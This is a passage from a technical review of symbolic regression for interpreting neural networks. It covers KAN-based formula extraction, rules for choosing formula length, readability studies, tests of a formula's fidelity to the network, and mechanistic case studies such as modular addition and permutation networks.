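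The spline is S2KAN's fallback when the library lacks a function. Bagrow and Bongard tested this by removing 1/x from the library and fitting sin(x)/x again. In three of five runs, one edge learned a pure sine and the other used a spline that matched 1/x with an R² above 0.9999. An analyst could recognise the missing function from that spline's shape. In the other two runs, splines remained on both edges and the factors were more complicated. An ordinary KAN did not separate the factors in any of five runs. With β raised to 30, the penalty removed the splines entirely in two of the S2KAN runs, and those models fitted badly.

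In the experiments, S2KAN kept some splines in every run on the airfoil noise and superconductor data, and none on the concrete or power plant data. The remaining splines are not short formulas, so an analyst who needs one must use another method to replace them or accept a partly symbolic model.

### One library function per unit

*Symbolic-KAN* (Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues, 2026) uses a different layout, in which each unit applies one library function to a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs. The finished model is therefore an ordinary network in which different units use different fixed functions, much like other networks of symbolic units.

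Training begins with several candidate sums per unit, usually three, each feeding a weighted mixture of all the library functions. A setting called the temperature controls how evenly the weights are spread. As the temperature falls, each mixture concentrates on one function, helped by a penalty on spread-out weights. The method then keeps the function with the largest weight in each mixture and one candidate sum per unit. It can also remove whole units. A second round of training refines the constants with these choices fixed.

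The simplest test was x² on inputs from 0 to 5. Symbolic-KAN kept one unit that passed x through and another that squared it, with a relative error of 0.001 per cent. A harder target, sin(3x)/(1 + x²) + 0.4 cos(5x), gave an error of 0.8 per cent. The selected functions included sines, a cosine and 1/(1 + x²), all of which appear in the target. But the network combines them differently, because the target multiplies a sine by 1/(1 + x²) and this network only adds and nests functions.

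In the other experiments, the network was given the form of a differential equation and had to find its solution, in some cases along with unknown constants. In one experiment, where the solution was sin³(6x), Symbolic-KAN's relative error was 0.06 per cent for x between −2 and 2 and 0.9 per cent for x between −4 and 4. On the wider range, a KAN built from Chebyshev polynomials and an ordinary network both had errors above 20 per cent.

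Contrary to what Faroughi and colleagues argue, the many sines and cosines the network selected are only weak evidence that it uncovered the correct form. Sines and cosines were two of the five functions in the library, and on the narrower range the network also selected exponentials and squares. It used 24 units in four layers, while two sine units in a single layer would represent the target exactly, since sin³(6x) = ¾ sin(6x) − ¼ sin(18x).

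The selected functions also changed between runs on the same system. For an oscillator, the first layer had five sines and a linear function when the data covered 20 time units, but four cosines and two sines when the data covered 50. Both models matched the motion to within 1 per cent. Faroughi and colleagues list the selected functions for each problem but do not report how often the formulas were correct.

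Symbolic-KAN has no splines, so every remaining unit must use a library function. When none is suitable, other units must compensate. The fit may still be good, but the finished formula doesn't show where the library was inadequate, whereas in S2KAN a leftover spline does. Faroughi and colleagues suggest a more modest use for the method, finding promising functions for a SINDy library. They also mention SINDy-KANs, which apply sparse regression to the individual edge functions of a KAN.

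### No certificate, and no direct route from an existing network

None of these methods proves that the functions it chooses are the best. GSR searches greedily, while GMP, S2KAN and Symbolic-KAN relax the choice during training and make it discrete at the end, so a different random start can lead to a different formula. Given the inputs and outputs of one S2KAN edge, exact selection could find the best few terms for that edge and prove that they are the best. But the proof would cover only that edge, and the example with x³ and √u shows that the best function for one edge may not be the best for the network.

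The network must also be a KAN, or Symbolic-KAN's variant of one, from the start. In all these experiments, the networks learned from data or equations, not from another network. To explain an existing network this way, an analyst would first have to train a KAN to imitate it. Any errors the KAN makes in imitating the original network can then add to the formula's errors in approximating the KAN.

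The number of edges is a further obstacle for language models. Tan and colleagues compressed each block of Qwen to 32 inputs and 8 outputs, but a single-layer KAN would still need 256 edges to imitate one block. At 2,500 training steps per edge, GSR would take 640,000 steps to convert them all. A single layer could only add up functions of separate inputs, so representing interactions between inputs would take more layers and more edges.

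## Deciding how many terms a reader can use

Exact selection finds the best formula with a given number of terms, but the analyst has to choose that number. The fit alone isn't enough to choose it, because allowing another term never raises the lowest achievable error on the sample. The analyst has to weigh accuracy against length, and how much length matters depends on what readers can do with a formula.

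### The curve of error against length

The usual approach is to find the best formula with one term, then with two, and so on, and plot the error against the number of terms. For the circuit network from earlier sections, which computes −0.4V − 0.02V² between 0 and 5 volts, the root-mean-square error is 1.37 with no terms, 0.056 with one, and zero with two.

The formulas on such a curve form a Pareto front, which means no other formula found is both shorter and more accurate than any of them. PySR also keeps a Pareto front, but it measures length by counting symbols. Each variable, constant and operation normally counts as 1, so the product x₀x₁ has length 3. In SymTorch's default settings, a sine or an exponential counts as 3.

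The simplest way to pick a point on the front is to set an error tolerance and take the shortest formula that meets it. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, used a rule of this kind on a formula that predicts loan defaults by multiplying powers of 42 features. They kept the fewest features that left the formula's accuracy on held-out data within 0.01 of its original score. In one run, seven features were enough. (The logarithm of such a product is a weighted sum of logarithms, so dropping a feature amounts to dropping a term.)

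The tolerance depends on the formula's purpose. If the formula will replace part of a network, the tolerance should be the largest error the rest of the system can handle. If the formula should describe the network's mistakes, the tolerance must be smaller than those mistakes. If the goal is to find the target law, there is little reason to set the tolerance below the network's error, because terms that reduce the error further may only describe how the network departs from the law. The circuit network's root-mean-square error against the law is 0.091. With that tolerance, the rule picks the one-term formula, which has the right form.

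### Why the Akaike criterion keeps almost every term

Many analysts would rather have a rule that sets the trade-off for them. Bertsimas and Gurnee chose the number of terms by minimising the corrected Akaike information criterion,

m ln(RSS/m) + 2k + 2(k + 1)(k + 2)/(m − k − 2),

where m is the number of measurements, RSS is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of terms. The first part rewards accuracy, the second charges 2 points per term, and the third is a correction that matters only for small samples.

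This works for noisy measurements. A useless term fits some of the noise by accident, which lowers the first part by about 1 point on average, whatever the sample size. The 2-point penalty is usually enough to keep such a term out.

When the network is noiseless, the leftover error is a fixed function of the inputs, and almost any library function will correlate slightly with it. Suppose the analyst queries the network 10,000 times and an extra term lowers the squared error by 1 per cent. The first part of the criterion changes by 10,000 × ln 0.99, or about −100 points. The penalty for the extra term adds 2 points, and the small-sample correction for ten terms totals 0.03. The term therefore stays, as would any term that lowers the squared error by more than 0.02 per cent. A function can do that if its correlation with the leftover error exceeds about 0.014.

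With 100 queries, the same term would have gained 1 point and failed the criterion, so the length of the formula depends on how many times the analyst happened to run the network. Bertsimas and Gurnee computed the criterion on held-out data, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a real 1 per cent improvement also appears in new samples from the same range. The Bayesian information criterion adds a penalty of ln m per term, which is 9.2 points here and only raises the threshold to 0.09 per cent. S2KAN's penalty follows the same formula, which may partly explain why S2KAN kept about 20 terms for x³ + x² + x.

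### PySR's score and a language model's arithmetic

PySR scores each formula on the front by comparing it with the next shorter one:

score = ln(previous error / new error) / (increase in length).

The score doesn't depend on the number of samples, but it measures only proportional reductions in error. A drop from 0.001 to 0.0001 therefore counts as much as a drop from 100 to 10.

Suppose the front has formulas of length 1, 3, 5 and 6, with errors of 100, 1, 0.9 and 0.3. The last three score 2.30, 0.05 and 1.10, so the formula of length 3 has the highest score. But PySR's default setting compares scores only among formulas whose error is at most 1.5 times the lowest on the front. That limit is 0.45 here, which leaves only the formula of length 6.

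Tan and colleagues used the score to pick formulas for the arithmetic of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They tested three tasks besides multiplication, which was described earlier. They had the model always choose the most probable next piece of text, so that the same question got the same answer each time. The model often added an explanation, so a program extracted the final number from each reply. Any extraction mistakes would have become part of the function they fitted.

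| Task | Correct formula | On the front? | Features of the selected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers | x₀ + x₁ | Yes | A factor of 1.07, two reciprocals and a sine |
| Multiplying three-digit numbers | x₀x₁ | Yes | An extra 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀) |
| Celsius to Fahrenheit | 9x/5 + 32 | Yes | Three reciprocals and a constant of 33.79 |
| Counting the 1s in six binary digits | x₀ + … + x₅ | No | Products of the first four digits only |

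(The printed temperature formula has probably lost a symbol. Taken literally, it converts 30 °C to about 32 °F instead of 86 °F.)

In three of the four tasks, the search found the correct formula, but the selection rule chose a longer one. Tan and colleagues conclude that Llama does these tasks mostly correctly but makes some systematic errors, which the longer formulas capture. The extra parts may instead fit a few odd answers in the sample and fail to predict new ones. The paper gives neither Llama's error rates nor the errors of the formulas on the front, so its results can't show which explanation is right. It also describes only the score, but if PySR's default filter was on, the filter alone could have excluded the correct formulas.

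The multiplication formula gives some reason to suspect the second explanation. Its extra part is tiny unless sin x₀ is close to 0.053, where the denominator passes through zero. The three-digit numbers closest to this point are 132, 223, 842 and 933. At 223, the absolute value of the extra part is more than 120, even allowing for rounding in the printed constants. The formula therefore implies that Llama's answer to 223 times any number is wrong by more than half. That could be true, but a spike like this can also reduce the total squared error by matching a single very large error in the sample.

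To tell the two explanations apart, an analyst could ask Llama to multiply new pairs of numbers, including several with 223, subtract the true product from each answer, and check whether the differences match the formula's extra part in sign and size. The analyst could also repeat the search on a different sample of questions, which should produce a similar extra part if the error is systematic and probably a different one if the first came from a few odd answers.

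Counting is even easier to check, because there are only 64 strings of six binary digits. The selected formula ignores the last two digits, so it predicts the same count for 000100 and 000111. Either Llama ignores them too or the search failed, and testing Llama on all 64 strings would show which. Tan and colleagues suggest the difficulty might be related to theoretical limits on counting in transformers, but those limits concern strings of any length, so they don't explain a failure on six digits.

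### What makes a formula hard to work out

None of these rules takes the reader into account. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls a model simulatable if a person can inspect all of it at once and calculate its output for a given input. It says symbolic regression aims for this by searching for short expressions. But a reader may also want to estimate a formula's output without calculating it in full, or to notice when the output is wrong. A reader who can do one of these things may not be able to do the others.

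Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, collected 2,672 answers from 334 people to questions about randomly generated formulas. They recruited people through universities, Twitter and a mathematics forum on Reddit. In half the questions, people had to work out a formula's output for given inputs or recognise its graph. In the other half, they had to say how the formula behaves as one variable changes, such as whether it stays bounded or becomes negative.

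The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by people's average confidence and fitted a readability score out of 100:

79.1 − 0.2s − 0.5n − 3.4a − 4.5c.

Here s is the number of symbols, n is the number of operations, and a is the number of non-arithmetic operations, meaning those other than +, −, × and ÷. The variable c is the number of times one non-arithmetic operation acts directly on the result of another, as in sin(cos x).

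Adding the term 3x to a formula lowers this score by 1.8 points, 3x₁x₂ by 2.7, 3 sin x by 5.9 and 3 sin(cos x) by 14.5. One nested term lowers the score about as much as eight linear ones. An analyst who limits only the number of terms ignores these differences, so a library should contain nested functions only when there is a good reason to expect them.

The score explains about half the variation in held-out data, with an average error of 26 per cent, so the difference between plain x₀x₁ (78) and the formula selected for Llama's multiplication (70) is too small to mean much. Virgolin and colleagues also combined questions about calculating a formula's output with questions about understanding its behaviour, so we can't tell from the results whether length affects the two differently.

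The researchers then used the score in place of length in a symbolic regression program. The most accurate formulas were often slightly longer than those found using length, but had fewer sines, exponentials and similar functions. They also had significantly lower error on new data in nine of 13 datasets. The researchers inspected the formulas and judged them easier to interpret, but did not test them on readers.

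### Predicting a model's output and spotting its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested how people use a formula to make decisions. In four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people either saw its coefficients or didn't. The two-feature and eight-feature versions made the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

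In the first two experiments, people guessed what the model would predict before seeing its answer. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed best, while those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even compared with people who saw no formula. The researchers had not planned to compare the eight-feature formula with no formula, but the result was the same in both experiments.

People who saw the two-feature formula made better guesses, but on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its coefficients. Most people would have been more accurate if they had accepted the predictions.

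To test whether people notice a model's mistakes, the researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The number of features had no strong effect on how much people corrected it.

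The researchers suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before seeing the model, and seeing the formula no longer put them at a disadvantage. In the fourth, the disadvantage returned, but a message pointing out the unusual layout largely removed it. These results support the researchers' explanation, although the experiments tested only non-experts on one task.

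The formula did help the researchers themselves find the model's mistakes. They designed the unusual apartment after seeing from the coefficients how much an extra bathroom added to the predicted price. A short formula may therefore be more useful to someone looking for failures than to someone who glances at it while making a decision.

### Rules, scorecards and formulas

A reader might do better with something simpler than a formula. Lumadjeng and colleagues turned their seven-feature loan formula into three other forms. The directional rule keeps only whether each feature raises or lowers the risk. The scorecard turns each feature into a yes-or-no condition worth up to five points, and the tally counts the conditions that hold. The table gives each version's average results over five runs. Accuracy is the area under the precision–recall curve, for which random guessing would score about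 0.10. Rank agreement measures how closely a version's ordering of applicants matches the full formula's, with 1 for identical orders.

| Version | Accuracy | Rank agreement with full formula |
|---|---|---|
| Full formula, 42 features | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Shortened formula | 0.885 | 0.846 |
| Directional rule | 0.642 | 0.568 |
| Scorecard | 0.329 | 0.206 |
| Tally | 0.300 | 0.196 |

Dropping features barely reduced accuracy but changed the order of applicants, so keeping accuracy within a tolerance doesn't guarantee fidelity. On a second credit dataset, the directional rule was about as accurate as the full formula (0.381 against 0.380), but its rank agreement was only 0.744.

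Lumadjeng and colleagues showed 36 people the four simplified versions for the loan data and for a fraud dataset. For every version, participants correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction in 92 to 100 per cent of their answers. They rated the directional rule, the scorecard and the tally as easier to understand than the shortened formula. Those who worked in finance or risk preferred the rule in 57 per cent of cases, while AI researchers preferred the scorecard or tally in 72 per cent. Few in either group chose the formula.

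The survey was small and exploratory, and participants didn't know how accurate each version was. They never saw the 42-feature formula, so we can't tell from the survey whether cutting it to seven features helped. The basic questions were too easy to reveal differences between the versions, which suggests that a reader can learn the direction of an effect from almost any of them.

Other work in 2026 measures readability without testing readers. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026) uses a language model to rate each formula's interpretability from 0 to 1. Mayrhuber et al. (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, propose a program that explains a formula in words at up to five levels of detail. The program converts each explanation back into a formula and compares the result with the original on 200 inputs. This comparison can show that the explanation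 is accurate, but a person may still not understand it.

### Variables that mean nothing to the reader

The apartment and loan studies used variables that people already understood. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) notes that researchers often equate interpretability with having few terms, and contrasts this with a definition that requires the terms to have a known physical meaning. By the second definition, even a two-term formula can be uninterpretable if its terms have no known physical meaning.

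This matters most for internal parts of a network, such as Qwen's layers, where the variables were 32 compressed activations without names or units. A reader could still calculate the output of a short formula in such variables, as Virgolin's respondents did with x₁ and x₂, but would find it much harder to notice a mistake. People can see that three bathrooms are odd in a one-bedroom apartment because they know what apartments are like, but nobody knows compressed activations that well. None of the three user studies tested whether readers notice mistakes in formulas with unfamiliar variables, and none showed readers a formula fitted to a neural network.

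## Testing the formula against the network

A short, readable formula may still describe the network badly. An analyst can check it with five tests, each more demanding than the last: the average error on new inputs, the largest error over a region, the error on inputs unlike those in the sample, the performance of the whole system when the formula replaces the network, and agreement with the network's internal computation.

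### Average error on fresh inputs

The analyst draws new inputs from the same distribution as the sample, runs both the network and the formula on them, and averages the squared difference between their outputs. The inputs must be new because some terms in the formula may match only a few odd outputs in the original sample. The extra part of the formula for Llama's multiplication may do this.

Researchers often report the result as R². An R² of 0.99 still means a typical error of a tenth of the output's standard deviation. Because R² depends on an average over inputs, it can also hide a large error on a few of them.

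### Largest error over a region

Suppose the circuit network had learned the law, −0.5V, perfectly except for one narrow spike. Three leftover ReLU units add

200 · [r(V − 2) − 2r(V − 2.005) + r(V − 2.01)]

to its output, where r(t) is t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. The spike rises from 0 at 2 volts to 1 at 2.005 volts and is back to 0 at 2.01 volts.

The formula −0.5V then has a root-mean-square error of 0.026 between 0 and 5 volts, and an R² of 0.999. But at 2.005 volts its error is 1, because the formula gives a rate of −1.0025 and the network gives −0.0025. The network's rate would mean that the capacitor had almost stopped discharging.

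Random testing can easily miss the spike, which covers only 0.2 per cent of the range. With 1,000 random voltages, there is a 13.5 per cent chance that none falls inside the spike and an 82 per cent chance that none falls where the error exceeds 0.9. The largest error in a sample is therefore only a lower limit on the true maximum. The analyst can often raise this limit by starting from the worst inputs found and moving in the direction that increases the error. That would not help here unless one of those inputs lay inside the spike, because the error is zero everywhere else.

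In three situations, an analyst can prove how large the error gets. The simplest is when the network has so few possible inputs that the analyst can run them all.

The second is when the network has only a few input variables and the analyst knows a limit on how fast the error can change. If the error changes by at most L per unit of input, the largest error anywhere is at most the largest error on an evenly spaced grid plus L/2 times the spacing. In the example, L is 200, so about 50,000 voltages spaced 0.0001 apart determine the largest error to within 0.01. With six inputs, a grid that fine would need about 10²⁸ points.

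The third is when the analyst has the network's weights and can give the problem to a mixed-integer solver. Consider a ReLU unit with input s, which lies between −A and B, and output a. The analyst adds a switch z, which is 0 or 1, and requires

a ≥ 0, a ≥ s, a ≤ Bz and a ≤ s + A(1 − z).

These conditions force a to equal s when z is 1 and to equal 0 when z is 0. The solver then maximises the difference between the network and the formula over a chosen region, and repeats this with the sign reversed. Branch and bound works as it does for selecting terms, and a gap of zero proves that no input in the region has a larger error than the one found. In the example, three switches are enough for the solver to prove that the largest error is 1.

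This encoding is exact if the network uses ReLU and the formula is linear. For terms such as V² or sin V, the solver needs upper and lower bounds on the curve, which it tightens by splitting the region into smaller pieces. It must bound the smooth activation functions in most current language models in the same way.

Problems of this kind are generally NP-hard. Vidal and Ferry report that mixed-integer solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly through better hardware. But one block of Qwen has 8,960 hidden units, which is probably too many for a solver to prove a useful bound over a wide range of the block's inputs. If the analyst can only query a network and knows no limit on its slope, no finite number of queries can prove a bound, because the output could always spike between the queried points.

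### Inputs unlike the sample

A formula that fits the network throughout the sampled region can still be inaccurate outside it. The output of a ReLU network with a single input V is a straight line once V is large enough, but a formula containing V² keeps curving, so the two eventually diverge.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) measured how simplified versions of transformers behave on unfamiliar inputs. They simplified attention rather than fitting formulas. Attention is the part of a transformer that compares lists of numbers, called keys and queries, to determine how much each earlier symbol contributes to the next prediction.

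The researchers trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The models had to predict closing brackets that came at least ten positions after their opening brackets. They then projected the second layer's keys and queries onto the directions along which these varied most in 1,000 training strings.

With only four directions, the simplified model matched nearly 100 per cent of the original's predictions on strings with familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. On more deeply nested strings, the original was about 75 per cent accurate. A simplified model with eight directions did badly on some strings at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled well.

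A second simplification put all the attention on the single highest-scoring symbol. It matched the original closely on every test except the deeply nested strings, where it was slightly more accurate. A simplified model can therefore make a network look worse or better at handling new inputs than it is.

Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer models on Java code and simplified one attention component at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The worst case was names that had already appeared in the code, where simplifying one component reduced agreement to 75 per cent on Java and to as little as 61 per cent on the other languages. But agreement was not clearly lower on Java code with deeper nesting, so passing a test on one kind of change in the data doesn't guarantee passing a test on another.

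They suggest that simplification may discard features that vary little across the sample but matter on harder inputs. Tan and colleagues compressed Qwen's activations in a similar way and tested their formulas on Wikipedia text, so their perplexity figures don't show how well the formulas would work on program code.

A formula that stops matching the network on shifted inputs describes the network less accurately, but it may still approximate the target law better than the network does. In the dark-matter study, for example, the formula predicted the excluded clumps better than the network did.

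### Refitting the formula on other samples

The analyst can also fit a new formula to each of several samples and see whether the formulas agree. Vafa and colleagues did this with their orbit transformer, whose predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999. They ran symbolic regression on the forces it predicted after its extra training, once for each of five samples of simulated solar systems. The search could use the masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r between planet and sun. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r².

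| Sample | Formula for the predicted force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp m₂)) |

None of the formulas contains all three variables, and three of them leave out the distance. As a control, the researchers trained a model directly on the true positions, velocities and masses. The same search on that model's predictions gave Newton's law for all five samples, so the search could find the law when the predictions followed it.

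The five formulas may not describe the transformer well either. The cosine of a sine or cosine always lies between 0.54 and 1, so the formulas for samples 2, 3 and 5 make the force nearly constant. The searches may have found no good formula in these variables. But if the predicted forces had followed one short law, the five searches should have found roughly the same formula.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello, whose top predictions were legal moves at least about 90 per cent of the time. When they trained some of these networks further to output the board, the boards they produced were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the true boards.

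### Using the formula in the whole system

The substitution test, which Tan and colleagues applied to layers of Qwen, shows which of a formula's errors matter when the formula is used. Errors can cancel or build up when a system applies the formula repeatedly, so the formula with the smallest average error isn't always the best.

Suppose an object moves at a constant speed of 1. One formula gives its speed as 1.01 everywhere, and another gives 1 + 0.05 sin(20πx), where x is the object's position. The first has a root-mean-square error of 0.01 and the second 0.035. But after 100 units of time, the first formula puts the object 1 unit too far ahead, while the second is off by about 0.13 because its errors mostly cancel.

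Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, found a similar difference. They wanted to find inputs that make a controlled system violate a safety requirement, a task known as falsification. Their test system was a magnet levitating above a coil, and their method repeated four steps:

1. They trained a small network on recorded runs of the system to predict its rates of change.
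2. They sampled rates from the network and used symbolic regression to find formulas of increasing complexity.
3. An optimiser used the chosen formula to find a control signal that should make the system violate the requirement.
4. They tried that signal on the system itself. If there was no violation, they added the run to the training data and started again.

The formula with complexity 30 fitted the sampled rates best. But when the researchers simulated whole runs, a formula with complexity 23 matched the recordings more closely. They therefore chose formulas by their error over whole runs.

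The researchers compared the simulations with recordings of the system, so the comparison doesn't show that the simpler formula matched the network more closely. The more complex formula may have done worse because it copied the network's mistakes more closely. The network was also trained on these recordings, so the comparison didn't test the formulas on new runs.

The third and fourth steps also test the formula, because an optimiser that looks for extreme behaviour may find inputs where the formula is wrong. Kötz and colleagues repeated the whole procedure ten times for each of three requirements. For two requirements, they found a real violation every time, within four rounds. For the third, they found one in six of the ten attempts. They report that when a round failed, it was usually because the optimiser had not reached a solution.

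In a psychological model studied by Fernandez and Li, formulas chosen only for a close fit rarely worked in use. They counted a formula as successful if, for each of the four parameters, its estimates correlated with the true values at more than 0.5 and fewer than half of them were at the limits of the parameter's range. When they searched by squared error alone, only 12 of 968 formulas succeeded. When they also rewarded accurate parameter estimates, 95 of 486 (19.5 per cent) did. Giving that reward ten times as much weight reduced the success rate to 2.1 per cent, so the search still needed squared error as a guide.

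The second condition was necessary because correlations alone can be misleading. The formula mentioned earlier, with 85 per cent of its starting-point estimates at the limits, still had correlations between 0.78 and 0.98 because its estimates tended to be at the correct end of the range.

The formulas were also much faster than the network. For 1,000 responses, one of the successful formulas took 0.01 milliseconds to evaluate, and the network took 1.1 seconds.

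A good result in a substitution test may only mean that the replaced part had little effect on the system, so the analyst needs a control like the removed blocks in the Qwen experiment. The test also does not show how the original part computed its output.

### Agreement with the network's internal computation

The same function can often be computed in several ways. To find out which way a network uses, researchers have to examine its internal parts and change them.

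The best-known example is addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network gives each possible answer c a score, and its prediction is the answer with the highest score. The researchers found that the scores were close to

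α₁ cos(w₁(a + b − c)) + … + α₅ cos(w₅(a + b − c)),

where each w is 2πk/113 and k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. They chose these five frequencies by examining the weights and then fitted the coefficients by least squares. The formula explained 95 per cent of the variance in the scores.

For the correct answer, a + b − c is zero or a multiple of 113, so every cosine equals 1. If all the coefficients are 1, the correct answer scores 5, and an answer that is one too high scores about −2.

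The presence of cosines in this formula is weak evidence about the mechanism, because any score that depends only on how far c is from the correct answer, regardless of direction, can be written as a constant plus a sum of 56 such cosines. The number of cosines is more informative. This network needed only five, while a network that scored the correct answer 1 and every other answer 0 would need all 56 in equal amounts.

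According to Nanda and colleagues, the network first turns a and b into sines and cosines, then combines them using identities such as cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v. They tested this account by changing the network and measuring its loss, the quantity that training reduces.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| 433 of 512 hidden units replaced by short formulas in sines and cosines | 0.00000025 |
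| Scores replaced by the five-cosine formula | 0.00000005 |
| Hidden layer restricted to the ten directions for the five frequencies | 0.00000012 |
| Those ten directions removed | 5.27 |

Random guessing would give a loss of 4.73, so removing the ten directions destroyed the network's ability to add. Restricting the hidden layer to those directions did not worsen its performance. The five-cosine formula did slightly better than the network, so the 5 per cent of variance it left out was not helping with the task.

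The numbers that first represent a and b contain six strong frequencies, but the later parts of the network appear to use only five. A formula fitted to the first stage would include the sixth, and its fit alone would not show that the sixth hardly matters, so these changes were necessary.

Other networks can learn the same task differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) summarises later work by Zhong and colleagues, who called this method the "clock" and found networks that used another, the "pizza". Some networks used several methods in parallel.

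### How the choice of functions affects the result

A mechanism can look complicated simply because the analyst has described it with the wrong functions. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies multiplication modulo 113. Earlier researchers had looked for the frequencies suited to addition in networks trained on this task. They found that the networks used nearly all of them, which suggested a less interpretable method than the one for addition.

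Multiplication becomes addition if each number is replaced by its discrete logarithm. For example, the powers of 3 modulo 7, starting with 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so the logarithms of 2 and 6 are 2 and 3. Their sum is 5, which is the logarithm of 5, the remainder when 2 × 6 is divided by 7. The network's representation of its inputs is sparse when expressed in sines and cosines of the logarithm, and its hidden units fall into clear groups by frequency.

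Modulo 113, a single complex wave in the logarithm of x spreads equally over all 112 non-zero frequencies of x itself. An analyst who needs 112 terms may therefore be using the wrong library to describe a simple network. Finding a sparse formula is more informative than failing to find one, but researchers can still disagree about the mechanism behind it.

### Two mechanisms for the same scores

Such a disagreement arose over networks that combine permutations, or rearrangements of a list. The network is given two of the 120 permutations of five items and must predict the permutation that has the same effect as applying them in turn.

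In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that such networks represent permutations as matrices and multiply them. Under their proposal, the score for a candidate answer c is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the product of the matrix for the true answer and the matrix for the inverse of c. The score is highest when c is correct.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks with the same design and reached a different conclusion. They found that the hidden units sort permutations into sets called cosets, such as all the permutations that put item 1 in position 5. The network scores each candidate answer by how many cosets contain both it and the true answer.

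Multiplying matrices and counting sets can give the same score, so a formula for the scores can't distinguish the two mechanisms, however well it fits. With ordinary 5 × 5 permutation matrices, the trace is the number of items that the candidate and the true answer put in the same position. (The proposed mechanism can use smaller matrices, which reduce the trace by 1 for every candidate.) If the candidate and the true answer agree on three of the five items, the trace is 3, and three sets of the "item 1 in position 5" kind contain them both.

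Stander and colleagues therefore looked at the hidden units. For each one, they exhaustively searched a library of every subgroup of the permutations (156 for five items) to find the one whose cosets best explained the unit's values before ReLU. Most units took nearly constant values within each coset.

They then changed the networks in ways whose effects they could specifically predict from their account. Each unit adds a number for the first permutation to a number for the second. In their account, the two numbers cancel exactly when the combined permutation belongs to the unit's coset. The table gives the average accuracy over 128 networks.

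| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Sign of the first number reversed | 0% |
| Sign of the second number reversed | 0% |
| Both signs reversed | 100% |
| ReLU replaced by absolute value | 100% |

The last result is the most informative. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so a unit's output can be zero even when the two numbers don't cancel. The absolute value of the sum is zero only when they cancel, so replacing ReLU with it should make the network's task easier if the account is right, and the loss did fall. Stander and colleagues say that an account based on matrix multiplication doesn't predict this.

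They argue that most of the evidence in *A Toy Model of Universality* fits both accounts, and they report that they could not reproduce the rest. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports that both accounts left out much of the networks' internal structure, and proposes a mechanism that combines them.

The 2024 paper tests its proposed mechanism with compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to prove a minimum accuracy with less computation than running the network on every input. This worked for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the others did not fit the proposed mechanism, so networks trained on the same task may need different explanations.

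### Misleading interventions

Changing a network's internal values can also mislead researchers, because it may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that some methods of changing activations along chosen directions can produce "interpretability illusions". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that this definition of an illusion would also exclude intuitive and desirable explanations, and they attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the methods.

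An intervention is more informative when competing accounts predict different results. Removing a set of important units would harm the permutation networks under either mechanism, but only the coset account predicted that taking the absolute value would improve them.

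## Recognising that the library lacks the right function

A formula may fail these tests because no small combination of library functions equals what the network computes, a problem called function-class mismatch. Exact selection can show that a formula is the best in the library, but that formula may still be poor, so the analyst needs other evidence to detect the mismatch.

### A network that computes absolute values

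A network with two ReLU units and output ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|. One unit returns x when x is positive, the other returns −x when x is negative, and each returns 0 otherwise. A study on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes small trained models with circuits that compute absolute values.

Suppose the library holds 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴, and the analyst samples x densely and evenly between −1 and 1. The table gives the best formulas with one, two and three terms. With two terms, a parabola and a quartic tie exactly.

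| Formula | Terms | R² between −1 and 1 | Value at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5/4)x² | 1 | 0.75 | 5 |
| 3/16 + (15/16)x² | 2 | 0.9375 | 3.94 |
| (35/16)x² − (21/16)x⁴ | 2 | 0.9375 | −12.25 |
| 15/128 + (105/64)x² − (105/128)x⁴ | 3 | 0.984 | −6.45 |
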